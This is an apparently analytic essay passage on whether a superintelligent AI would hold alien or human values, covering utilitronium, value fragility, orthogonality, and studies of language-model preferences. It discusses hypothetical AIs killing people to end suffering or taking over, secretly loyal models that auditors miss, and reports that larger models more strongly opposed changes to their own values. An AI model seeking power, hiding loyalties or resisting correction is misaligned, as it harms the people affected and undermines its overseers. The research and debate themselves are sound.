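Suppose you tell the AI to maximise pleasure. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to other sensations, not a sensation itself. The AI could therefore alter everyone's brain to add as much gloss as possible to a single experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. If you define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind, the AI could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest number it can hold.

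Minimising suffering is worse. The genie could painlessly kill everyone, since people who don't exist don't suffer.

Satisfying people's desires also has problems, though it sounds safer because it leaves the choice to them. One person's desires often contradict each other, and satisfying one person can frustrate another. The genie would find it easier to change people's desires than to build a world that meets them, so people might again end up on the ground, this time wanting nothing else. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned of an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". Strict rules can instead leave the AI with no permitted action, as when a rule forbids harming anyone but every option, including doing nothing, would harm somebody.

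Muehlhauser and Helm take people's dislike of these worlds as evidence that each theory leaves out something people care about. A committed hedonist could reply that the dislike is a prejudice. The literal genie is also based on an older picture of AI, in which a programmer writes a precise theory into the machine. A language model can infer that someone who asks for less suffering does not want to be killed.

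Common sense would not help, though, if the person giving the instruction really meant it. An obedient superintelligence could understand every objection to a universe of tiny, blissful minds and build it anyway because its owner, after thinking it over, wanted one. Muehlhauser and Helm favour theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions. An AI with such a goal would still need to know which conditions are ideal and whose wishes to include.

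### Utilitronium as a serious proposal

A few people would tell a dominant AI to maximise pleasure and would not regret the result. Classical utilitarians count happiness equally, whoever has it. A human brain uses much of its energy for seeing, moving and remembering. If matter designed only for bliss could produce a thousand units of happiness from the energy a brain needs to produce one, every brain left as it is would mean 999 fewer units of happiness. The real ratio is unknown, but the argument works for any ratio above one.

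Utilitarianism began as an ethic for legislators, but it also gives utilitarians a reason to care about utilitronium now. Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, points out that a strict utilitarian can't treat happiness as less important just because it lies far in the future. If utilitronium is technically possible, working towards it seems to be a duty even if nobody can make any for thousands of years. The "shockwave" in his title is a wave of self-copying probes that would spread utilitronium at nearly the speed of light through our galaxy and then the surrounding supercluster. The expansion of the universe would probably put galaxies beyond that out of reach.

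Pearce, who also believes that a full superintelligence would have to care about suffering, compares utilitronium with what he calls gradients of bliss. People have a hedonic set-point, the level of mood they tend to return to after good or bad events. Biotechnology might raise it so far that the worst moments of a future life were better than the best moments of a present one. Moods would still rise and fall, so people could tell good choices from bad ones. Uniform bliss would remove that information and leave nobody with a reason to maintain anything, and Pearce thinks it is incompatible with intelligence or critical insight.

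Most people probably dislike the idea of being converted into utilitronium because of the loss of self. Someone with a higher set-point would keep most of their memories, values and preferences, but someone who was converted would intuitively be gone. Pearce isn't sure that this should count for much. He notes that people seldom complain that an orgasm lasts too long, even though they lose their sense of self during it, and wonders whether anyone should want a much greater bliss to stop.

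His compromise is to leave the world of intelligent beings alone and convert everything else. You would probably not mind if a rock on the far side of the moon became utilitronium. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting the compromise, since sparing the Sun and its planets in a galaxy of 100 billion stars gives up about one part in 100 billion of the possible bliss. A strict maximiser would still refuse to give up even that much unless it had to bargain, and a singleton does not have to. People who want the galaxy to contain art, friendship or wilderness might also object.

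Pearce thinks the prospect of utilitronium could motivate only a rare kind of person, one drawn to simple and elegant systems. An AI would therefore pursue it only if someone put such a person in charge or if the AI simplified human values by itself. A model that learned its values from human writing was probably trained on many more objections to the idea than endorsements. But people who hold simple moral theories may be unusually willing to act on them. In his 2012 paper, Pearce wrote that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes or unstable dictators. He mainly meant compassionate people who want to end all suffering and have the skills to use bioweapons or AI.

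### Whether value is fragile

A universe containing only pleasure looks poor because people care about other things too. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) makes the much stronger claim that an AI could have nearly all human values and still produce a future worth almost nothing because one was missing.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind that shared every human value except the wish not to do the same thing over and over would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He thinks that intelligent beings need not feel boredom, and that most possible agents would try new things only until they found a good option, and then stick with it.

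Another mind might value the feelings that people enjoy but not their connection to anything real. It would feel that it had made discoveries, found love and helped friends, but none of this would have happened. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible. He concludes that losing any one of several values would be enough to destroy all value.

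He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories no present human could understand, but he doesn't expect one to appear unless whoever shapes the future values such things.

*Complexity of value*, a reference entry on LessWrong, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. According to the entry, nobody could write the list as a page of computer code. This was a serious obstacle when people expected to program values by hand, but a network with billions of adjustable numbers has room for a long list. Yudkowsky goes further, claiming that human values are also fragile, meaning that leaving one item off the list can ruin the result.

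Whether it does depends on how the items combine. For example, an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among ten goods, and the ideal division gives each good 10 units. One way to measure total value is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten amounts together and takes the tenth root. Another is to add up the square roots of the amounts, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before.

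| How the AI divides 100 units | Geometric mean | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units to each of the ten goods | 10 | 31.6 |
| 11 units to each of nine goods, 1 to the tenth | 8.7 | 30.8 |
| 11.11 units to each of nine goods, 0.01 to the tenth | 5.5 | 30.1 |
| The same amount to each of nine goods, nothing to the tenth | 0 | 30 |
| All 100 units to one good | 0 | 10 |

If an AI omits one good entirely, the geometric mean falls from 10 to 0, so Yudkowsky's claim is right on that measure. But the sum of square roots falls only from 31.6 to 30, so the claim is badly wrong if value is measured that way.

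Even on the first measure, the damage comes from leaving a good out completely. An AI that gives the tenth good one unit instead of ten keeps 87% of the value, and one that gives it a thousandth of its proper share still keeps more than half. This supports an objection by the researcher Katja Grace, cited in Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual ways of differing slightly from human values, since each deletes a whole value. We can learn little from them about an AI that has every human value but weighs some wrongly.

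People probably combine goods in both ways. Consciousness seems to act like a factor in a product, because beauty and knowledge would mean little to most people if nobody ever experienced them. Humour is more like a term in a sum, because a world without jokes would be poorer but hardly worthless.

*Better Futures* (2025), an essay series from the AI-preparedness nonprofit Forethought, uses a harsher model than the geometric mean. It calculates the value of a future by multiplying several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Only one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. The essays compare this with a person who has good health, work and friends but also has severe depression, which can cancel most of the benefit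 of the rest.

The five factors are independent in this model, which seems unlikely if one agent controls all of them. An AI that cared about happiness and freedom would probably try to ensure diversity too. People might also accept a future with a low score. Forethought gives extinction a value of 0 and an exceptionally good future a value of 1, so a world at 0.4 could be wonderful to live in and still achieve less than half of what was possible. Values below zero are possible too, since an AI with a slightly wrong goal could keep minds alive to do something terrible to them.

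An AI's power also affects how much it produces of the goods it neglects. An AI that has to work with existing people and institutions will tend to produce those goods along with the ones it wants, because money, education and health make people happier, help them get what they want, and lead to more knowledge and friendship. An AI that can design minds from scratch can produce happiness without the others. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart. Two goals can go together in every ordinary situation but diverge when someone searches a much larger space for the extreme case of one of them. The term is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that measures stop being reliable once people aim at them.

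Carlsmith explains how this could lead to complete fragility. If the connection breaks down altogether, you should expect the best possible future by the AI's standards to be about as good by yours as a random arrangement of matter. But he adds that someone still has to show when and why the connection would break down. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* defines a wrong goal as catastrophic if, as the power behind it grows, the expected human value falls below some level and stays there, no matter which optimiser pursues the goal. In the table, omitting one good is catastrophic in this sense under the geometric mean, but under the sum of square roots, value never falls below 30.

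### A few people's wishes

An AI could also understand human values completely and accurately but serve only the people who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

Anyone trying to seize a country has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep government offices running, and if enough of them refused, the attempt failed. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace them with AIs that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons.

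Someone could also hide a loyalty inside AIs that other people trust. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that made the model. If the model helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army or government might then adopt a successor without knowing whose interests it advances.

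Researchers can already train simple versions of such loyalties into open models, and auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect them. The 2026 paper also mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from helping that individual seize power, and it can be explained without a conspiracy, but it shows that a model can give one person special weight without users being told.

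Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts these loyalties by how much judgement they require. They range from a particular phrase triggering a particular action to the model constantly deciding for itself whether and how it could help its principal. A coup would probably need a loyalty close to the second kind, which is harder to build. Auditors looking for secret loyalties have an advantage over those looking for unknown goals, because only a limited number of people could have inserted a loyalty and would benefit from it.

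A coup might not put human values in charge. A commenter on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work argues that it would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AIs with enormous power and couldn't easily bring in other people to supervise them. If the AIs then gave the power to the plotters as instructed, that would be good evidence that the AIs were under control. If they kept it, the result could be as alien as anything Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

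A successful plotter would probably be more ambitious than the average person and less troubled by doing harm. Much of what anyone wants is for themselves, their family or their community. A ruler could satisfy nearly all such wishes with a tiny share of the Earth's resources, and might then be generous with the rest. Carlsmith warns against counting on this generosity. It is a convenient assumption about what people would do with unlimited power, and few have ever been in a position to test it.

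Distributing power makes this kind of distortion less likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would be less effective against a hidden loyalty, because copies of the same model could spread it to all of those countries.

### Whether people's values would look alien to one another

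A kinder ruler might not solve the problem. Carlsmith asks whether even decent people would find one another's values alien if a superintelligence turned each person's values into a consistent goal and rearranged the universe to suit it.

Carlsmith begins with friends of his who would be happy with two of Yudkowsky's own examples, endlessly repeated bliss and wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. If Yudkowsky is right, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value, so from his point of view they are paperclip maximisers. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree about exactly which state is the most blissful. If small errors in a definition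 of happiness destroy most of its value, as Yudkowsky has suggested, each faction would regard the others' utilitronium as nearly worthless.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. The lines all follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in the opposite direction. Moral theories likewise agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because people developed all of them to fit familiar cases. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends covering the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone sing songs of praise forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

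Yudkowsky's argument about AIs gives a reason to doubt that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. An agent can discover that a belief about the world is false when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable happens when it has a bad goal. An AI that reflects on its values could therefore settle on any of a great many consistent sets. Carlsmith sees no reason why this should apply only to AIs. Humans have similar brains and upbringings, which may be enough to lead them to similar conclusions, but he thinks nobody has yet shown this.

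Carlsmith also takes the argument to an absurd conclusion that neither he nor Yudkowsky accepts. If any difference in values ruins the future, you can trust only your present self with it. You couldn't even trust yourself next year, because by then reading a book or falling in love may have changed your values a little. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that if the argument fails for differences between humans, it may also be weaker than it looks when applied to AIs.

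Suppose you want 10 units of each of ten goods, and you value a future by the geometric mean of the amounts it provides. If a ruler who cares about all ten provides 15 units of five and 5 units of the others, that future is worth 8.7 out of 10 to you, even though some goods get three times as much as others. If the ruler leaves out one good that you consider essential, the future is worth nothing to you. People who disagree about how much various things matter could therefore live quite happily under each other's rule, but a person who cares about ten things could not live happily under someone who cares only about pleasure.

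It is hard to say how common the severe kind of disagreement is among humans. Few people would call friendship or knowledge worthless, but many more would forbid something that others regard as essential, such as the worship of other gods. Religious believers and atheists may each think that the other's ideal world lacks the most important thing.

People with such differences now live together largely because none of them can impose their own ideal world on the rest. Carlsmith suggests that fear of a misaligned superintelligence is therefore partly a fear of unchecked power, whoever holds it.

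A reader of his essay objects that people shouldn't fear powerful newcomers just for having different values. Every child born has somewhat different values from yours and slightly reduces your share of the world's power, but you are probably not worse off in a world of 8 billion people than in one of 800 million. The reader doubts that billions of AIs somewhat smarter than humans would be any different, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against people. The comparison is reasonable for newcomers who have to trade and compromise with everyone else, but a single dominant AI would not have to do either.

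## The case that intelligence would find the right values

Most of the arguments so far, whether for paperclips, microscopic smiles or one ruler's wishes, depend on the assumption that an AI could understand people perfectly and still want any of these things. Some philosophers and AI researchers disagree and think a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to care about what really matters, whatever it wanted at first, so the choice between alien and human values is a false one. Heylighen also refuses to separate intelligence from values, but he relies on what language models learn from human text, while this claim covers any mind, even one that has never read human writing.

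### Pearce's argument from pain

David Pearce starts from pain and pleasure. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, describes "full-spectrum superintelligence" as mastery of both the formal and the subjective properties of mind. Formal properties are the kind that mathematics and physics can describe, while subjective ones are what experiences feel like to whoever has them. His 2012 paper contains an argument with four premises:

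1. Agony and bliss are facts about the world, as objective as the mass of an electron.
2. Their importance is part of what they are.
3. Anyone who fully understands such an experience cares about it.
4. A superintelligence would fully understand the experiences of every being that has them.

If all four claims are true, a superintelligence would want to end suffering and create happiness. An AI that turned people into paperclips would have missed something basic about them, so it would not be fully intelligent.

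In support of the second premise, Pearce doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense. Someone whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first working out how an "ought" can follow from an "is".

Sociopaths seem to refute the third premise, since some are very clever and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. Pearce replies that they know about the suffering only as a fact, without grasping how it feels to the victim. He contrasts them with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which seeing someone else get cut can cause a stab of pain. He thinks anyone who felt other people's pain as their own could not wantonly hurt them.

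Pearce accepts that wanting your own happiness doesn't imply wanting everyone's, and notes that Genghis Khan wasn't trying to spread universal bliss. But he regards selfishness as a failure of understanding. He argues that your own pain seems more important than a stranger's because you have access only to yours, and that a mind that could take up every point of view would not make this mistake.

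The third premise still looks doubtful. An agent that feels your pain has a reason to stop feeling it, but it could do that by looking away instead of helping you. A superintelligence might simulate your pain briefly to predict what you will do, then delete the simulation. Pearce's argument requires it to care about you permanently, and more than about anything else it wants.

Even if Pearce is right, people might not like the result. He says that full-spectrum superintelligence need not be friendly to humans in particular, and he finds it unclear why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on existing in their present form. It might rearrange your matter into "a blissful smart angel". The values of such an AI are hard to call either alien or human, because it would care about happiness, as nearly everyone does, but it would do so because it had discovered that happiness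 matters, not because humans value it.

### A machine that feels nothing

Pearce calls the paperclip maximiser "recognisably autistic rather than incomprehensibly alien", using "autistic" loosely, and rather unfairly, for formal reasoning without an understanding of other minds. In his view, people who are unusually good at this kind of reasoning design intelligence tests that measure it and leave out social understanding. They then imagine a superintelligence as a mind with vastly more of the same ability. He therefore sees the paperclip maximiser as the product of a narrow human idea of intelligence. A truly alien mind, he thinks, would have kinds of experience that no human has had.

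Pearce also doubts that digital computers can have unified experience. When you watch a red ball roll past, different parts of your brain process its colour, edges and motion, yet you see one ball. Nobody knows how the brain does this, a puzzle philosophers call the binding problem. Pearce argues that separate processors could not add up to one mind, any more than the population of China could. He conjectures that brains manage it through quantum coherence, in which many particles act as a single system. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat would destroy any such large-scale state in a brain within about 10^-13 seconds, which seems far too short to be useful. Pearce says that his view is not mainstream and that experiments could refute it. In later slides, *full spectrum superintelligence*, he calls classical computers' ignorance of sentience "architecturally hardwired".

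This doubt makes Pearce's main argument much less reassuring. If digital computers can't feel, no AI running on present chips could understand suffering in the way that is supposed to make it kind. He accepts that somebody could program an unfeeling machine to turn the world into utilitronium, or into its opposite, "dolorium", and that the machine would not understand what it was doing.

He did suggest that such a machine would be bad at predicting people, so humans could outwit it. That was more plausible in 2012 than it is now. The language model kept track of a hidden motive when it had David write a lukewarm reference for Linda, whether or not it felt anything. So an agent without feelings may still be able to steer the world, which is a reason to reject the fourth premise for any AI that is merely powerful enough to take over.

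Feelings may not be necessary for moral concern either. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without sentience could in principle have the two "moral powers" that the philosopher John Rawls attributed to persons, one of which involves an effective desire to act justly. If so, an unfeeling AI could be moral, but the argument gives no reason to think that this is likely.

### If there are moral truths

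A more general argument, which does not depend on pain, starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) uses the term "natural alignment" for the possibility that an AI comes to share human values by discovering the same moral truths. If those truths are like mathematical ones, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding them.

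To be moral, a superintelligence would also have to act on the moral truths it discovered. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) examines an argument that it would, based on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are knowable moral truths and internalism is correct, a superintelligence would apparently have to be moral.

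In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism, so between 7% and 41% favoured both. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be about 27%, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

Dung accepts internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it would make a machine behave well, because it only limits how we can describe the machine's judgements. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong, then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, because internalists define a sincere moral judgement as one that motivates.

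The same reply works against Pearce's third premise. If "fully understanding" agony includes caring about it, a paperclip maximiser lacks full understanding by definition, but it may still understand enough to take over the world. If "fully understanding" agony means only understanding it well enough to predict and plan, the premise is no longer obviously true.

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis in a similar way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows that agony will hurt as much on Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be brilliant at prediction and planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.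 He also argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI could lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom can therefore grant Pearce's first three premises and deny the fourth.

Some designs also make the goal a clearly separate part. Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, argues that superintelligent agents could have essentially any goal. A version of the paper titled *General purpose intelligence* gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives simpler worlds more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected score. The method works whatever the score measures. No computer could run AIXI itself, though computable variants exist in theory.

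Dung finds some support in current practice for the view that ability does not limit goals, since developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. He leaves open whether an AI could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks regardless of which reward it was trained on. If it could not, general ability might place some limits on goals.

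### Whether a clever enough AI would reconsider

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow for how people use it. They argue that if a superintelligence outdoes people at almost everything, it should outdo them at ethics too. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing and give it up, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

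Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could change its goal but usually wouldn't. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always lead to fewer paperclips, so it would decide not to. If it did switch because ecosystems seemed worthier, then making paperclips had never been its final goal.

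Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The other AI will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so yields the most paperclips. Häggström denies that reflection alone would improve an AI's goals, but he admits that moral realism leaves the question partly unsettled.

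In humans, intelligence and decency may go together to some extent. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But these people had human brains and upbringings, so their example is weak evidence about minds that have neither.

Language models provide better evidence that a superintelligence would understand human values than that it would care about them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports asking a model what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This makes it hard to believe that a superintelligence would misunderstand such a request, but a model that didn't care about people could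 give the same answer.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find kindness useful for its other goals, develop lasting kind dispositions, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think people can't count on any of these without deliberate design. The incentive to be kind would be weakest for an AI in sole control, because nobody could reward or punish it.

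### Goertzel's objection to fixed goals

Häggström's reply works only if the AI has a fixed goal and judges every change by it. Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build general AI, thinks this is the wrong picture of a mind. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complains that the orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible "in principle". He writes that the atoms of your head could also, in principle, rearrange themselves into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about it. He cares about which goals the AIs that people actually build and teach are likely to have.

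Goertzel sees the paperclip maximiser as a problem with one approach to AI, in which a system maximises a reward that somebody has specified. He prefers open-ended intelligence, an idea from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a system keeps revising its goals as it interacts with the world. Children, for instance, get better at getting what they want as they grow up, but they also come to want different things. Goertzel expects an AI's first goals to be scaffolding that it later leaves behind, and he finds it very unlikely that a superhuman mind would organise itself around "such an extremely stupid goal" as paperclips.

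Making paperclips is a stupid goal for a person, given what people want. To call it stupid for every mind, Goertzel would need something like moral realism. Without that, he can still argue that complex minds rarely end up with simple goals, which is plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a complicated mix of drives.

Goertzel does not predict that a superintelligence would keep human values either. He partly agrees that one that modified itself would probably end up with goals that have little in common with ours. He mainly disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about whether this would be likely to kill everyone. His objection therefore counts much more against the paperclip scenario than against alien values in general.

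Current AI is trained partly by reinforcement learning, which is close to the approach Goertzel criticises, and partly by pre-training on human writing, which is closer to what he hoped for.

### How much the view changes the odds

Even someone who doubts this argument has reason to give it some weight. Suppose alien values are 50% likely if intelligence does nothing to correct an AI's goals. For intelligence to correct them, there must be moral truths, the AI must discover them, the discovery must change what it wants, and that change must come before it does anything irreversible. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, there is a 24% chance that all four hold, and the probability of alien values falls to 38%. It falls to 17% if each condition has a 90% chance, but only to 49% if each has a 40% chance.

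Even an AI that would eventually find the right values could find them too late to prevent a catastrophe. After a fast takeoff, it might dismantle the Earth a month before it understood why that was wrong.

If greater intelligence leads an AI to the right values, alien values become less likely, but people would not accept all of the futures that become more likely instead. If classical utilitarianism is the moral truth, an AI that discovered this might rightly convert everyone into utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible.

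## What the motives of present models show

Researchers can't question a superintelligence yet, but they can study the models that companies might build one from. A simple first step is to give a model a survey that thousands of people have taken and see where its answers fall among theirs.

### Where models fall among people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of what people care about. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they put 150,000 queries to each model, spread over 625 scenarios. They turned all the answers into scores on ten values that psychologists use to describe people: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

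The distance between two sets of ten scores is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them. Two people are typically 0.527 apart. The closed models, which companies run without releasing the networks, are on average 0.984 from the global human average, or 86.7% farther than two people typically are from each other. The open models, which anyone can download, are on average 0.752 from it, or 42.7% farther. A difference of 0.31 on every value would give a distance of 0.984, and a difference of 0.17 on every value would give 0.527.

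Individual models vary a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 185.8% further from the average than two people typically are from each other, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was only 15.3% further. One small open model, Hunyuan 7B, was closer to the average than two people usually are to each other. The distances Zhang and colleagues list for twelve closed models average about 80% above the human figure, a little less than the 86.7% they report. All ten open models on their list are small, so the difference between the two groups may come entirely from size and the amount of post-training rather than openness.

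Zhang and colleagues also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the twelve closed models were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine are OpenAI's GPT models, so the pattern partly reflects one company's methods. The open models were more scattered, and only one of the ten was closest to this type. The closed models resemble this type mostly because they score high on stimulation and self-direction. Power was not among the three strongest values of any closed model on the list.

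Models are also more uniform than people. About half of the models on the list varied less in their answers than the people of the least varied country. If one of these models came to rule the world, its values would be narrower than those of any country's people.

However, a survey like this could not detect alien values, because all ten scores measure things people care about. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still get a score for each. A large distance shows that a model weighs human concerns in an unusual way, which is relevant to whether people would accept its rule but hardly relevant to whether its goals came from people.

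It is also unclear how firmly models hold these values. In two small open models, Zhang and colleagues shifted six or seven of the ten values enough to meet their threshold by changing only the prompt. The value placed on power shifted only with further training.

What an AI would do with its values also depends on what it thinks the world is like. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models an eighteen-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. An "alive" world has intentions rather than running like an indifferent machine. On average, the models scored lower on all four scales than a sample of 5,171 adults, with the largest gap for "alive" and the smallest for "enticing". Claude Opus 5, however, came close to the human average on "good", "safe" and "enticing".

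Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. When trained only to predict text, it scored within the normal human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three, so the low scores do not seem to come from human writing. But this is a single network, and the effect of post-training differs between developers. Zhang and colleagues found that it moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but moved early Llama models in a rather different direction.

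A gloomy view of the world is a belief rather than a goal, so an AI that thought the world was dangerous might protect people or lock them up, depending on what it wanted.

A more basic weakness of questionnaires as evidence about motives is that a model may give the answers that post-training rewards without holding the values, as an actress can answer in character. Questionnaires can still show how the assistant presents itself, and how this changes with training or differs between companies. To learn about motives, researchers also need to know whether a model's answers are consistent with one another and whether the values it states affect what it does.

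### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' answers were consistent with one another. They made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". They repeated the questions with the options reversed, since models often favour the first option.

They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

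Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the mean for x is one point higher than for y and both variances are 0.5, the AI should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. An AI has coherent preferences if one set of means and variances also predicts choices that the researchers left out when they calculated the set.

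Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on much the same text, which would mean that the preferences come largely from human writing.

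Some of these preferences were ugly. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues inferred the exchange rate between lives from the model's comparisons of different numbers of lives. They fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. For example, if a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The same model may deny that it prefers any nationality if asked directly.

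Human lives, nationality and self-interest are all human concerns, so an AI that used these exchange rates to govern would have distorted human values rather than alien ones. Other results were mixed. Larger models more strongly opposed gaining power by force, but they also more strongly opposed future changes to their own values.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Two later studies give reasons to doubt that such choices reveal real values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit numbers to a fixed list of choices, and that a real preference should carry over to new cases. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with the same 30 statements. For each pairing of an outcome with a statement, a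 model passed if it chose each version over the statement at least as often as it chose any worse version.

GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time when it answered straight away and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not always increase with size. But the test is very strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% between two versions counts as a failure. If the seven rates came in random order with no ties, only one set in 5,040 would pass. The models are therefore much less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues suggest, but far more coherent than chance would produce.

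Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more serious problem. They first confirmed that seven models made coherent choices, and could predict about 94% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges compared the work written for high-ranked outcomes with the work written for low-ranked ones, without seeing the promises.

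Work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman urged a model to try hard, the result won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better and the judges could have noticed. If GPT-4o really cared ten times as much about Japanese lives, you might expect it to write a better essay to save them. Its exchange rate may instead be a consistent pattern of answers that doesn't reflect any motive.

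Promising that the work would support a harmful cause did make a difference. Models chose that work in only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached. Developers had probably trained the models to reject the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the models may have avoided the work because they cared about the harm, or only out of a habit of refusing.

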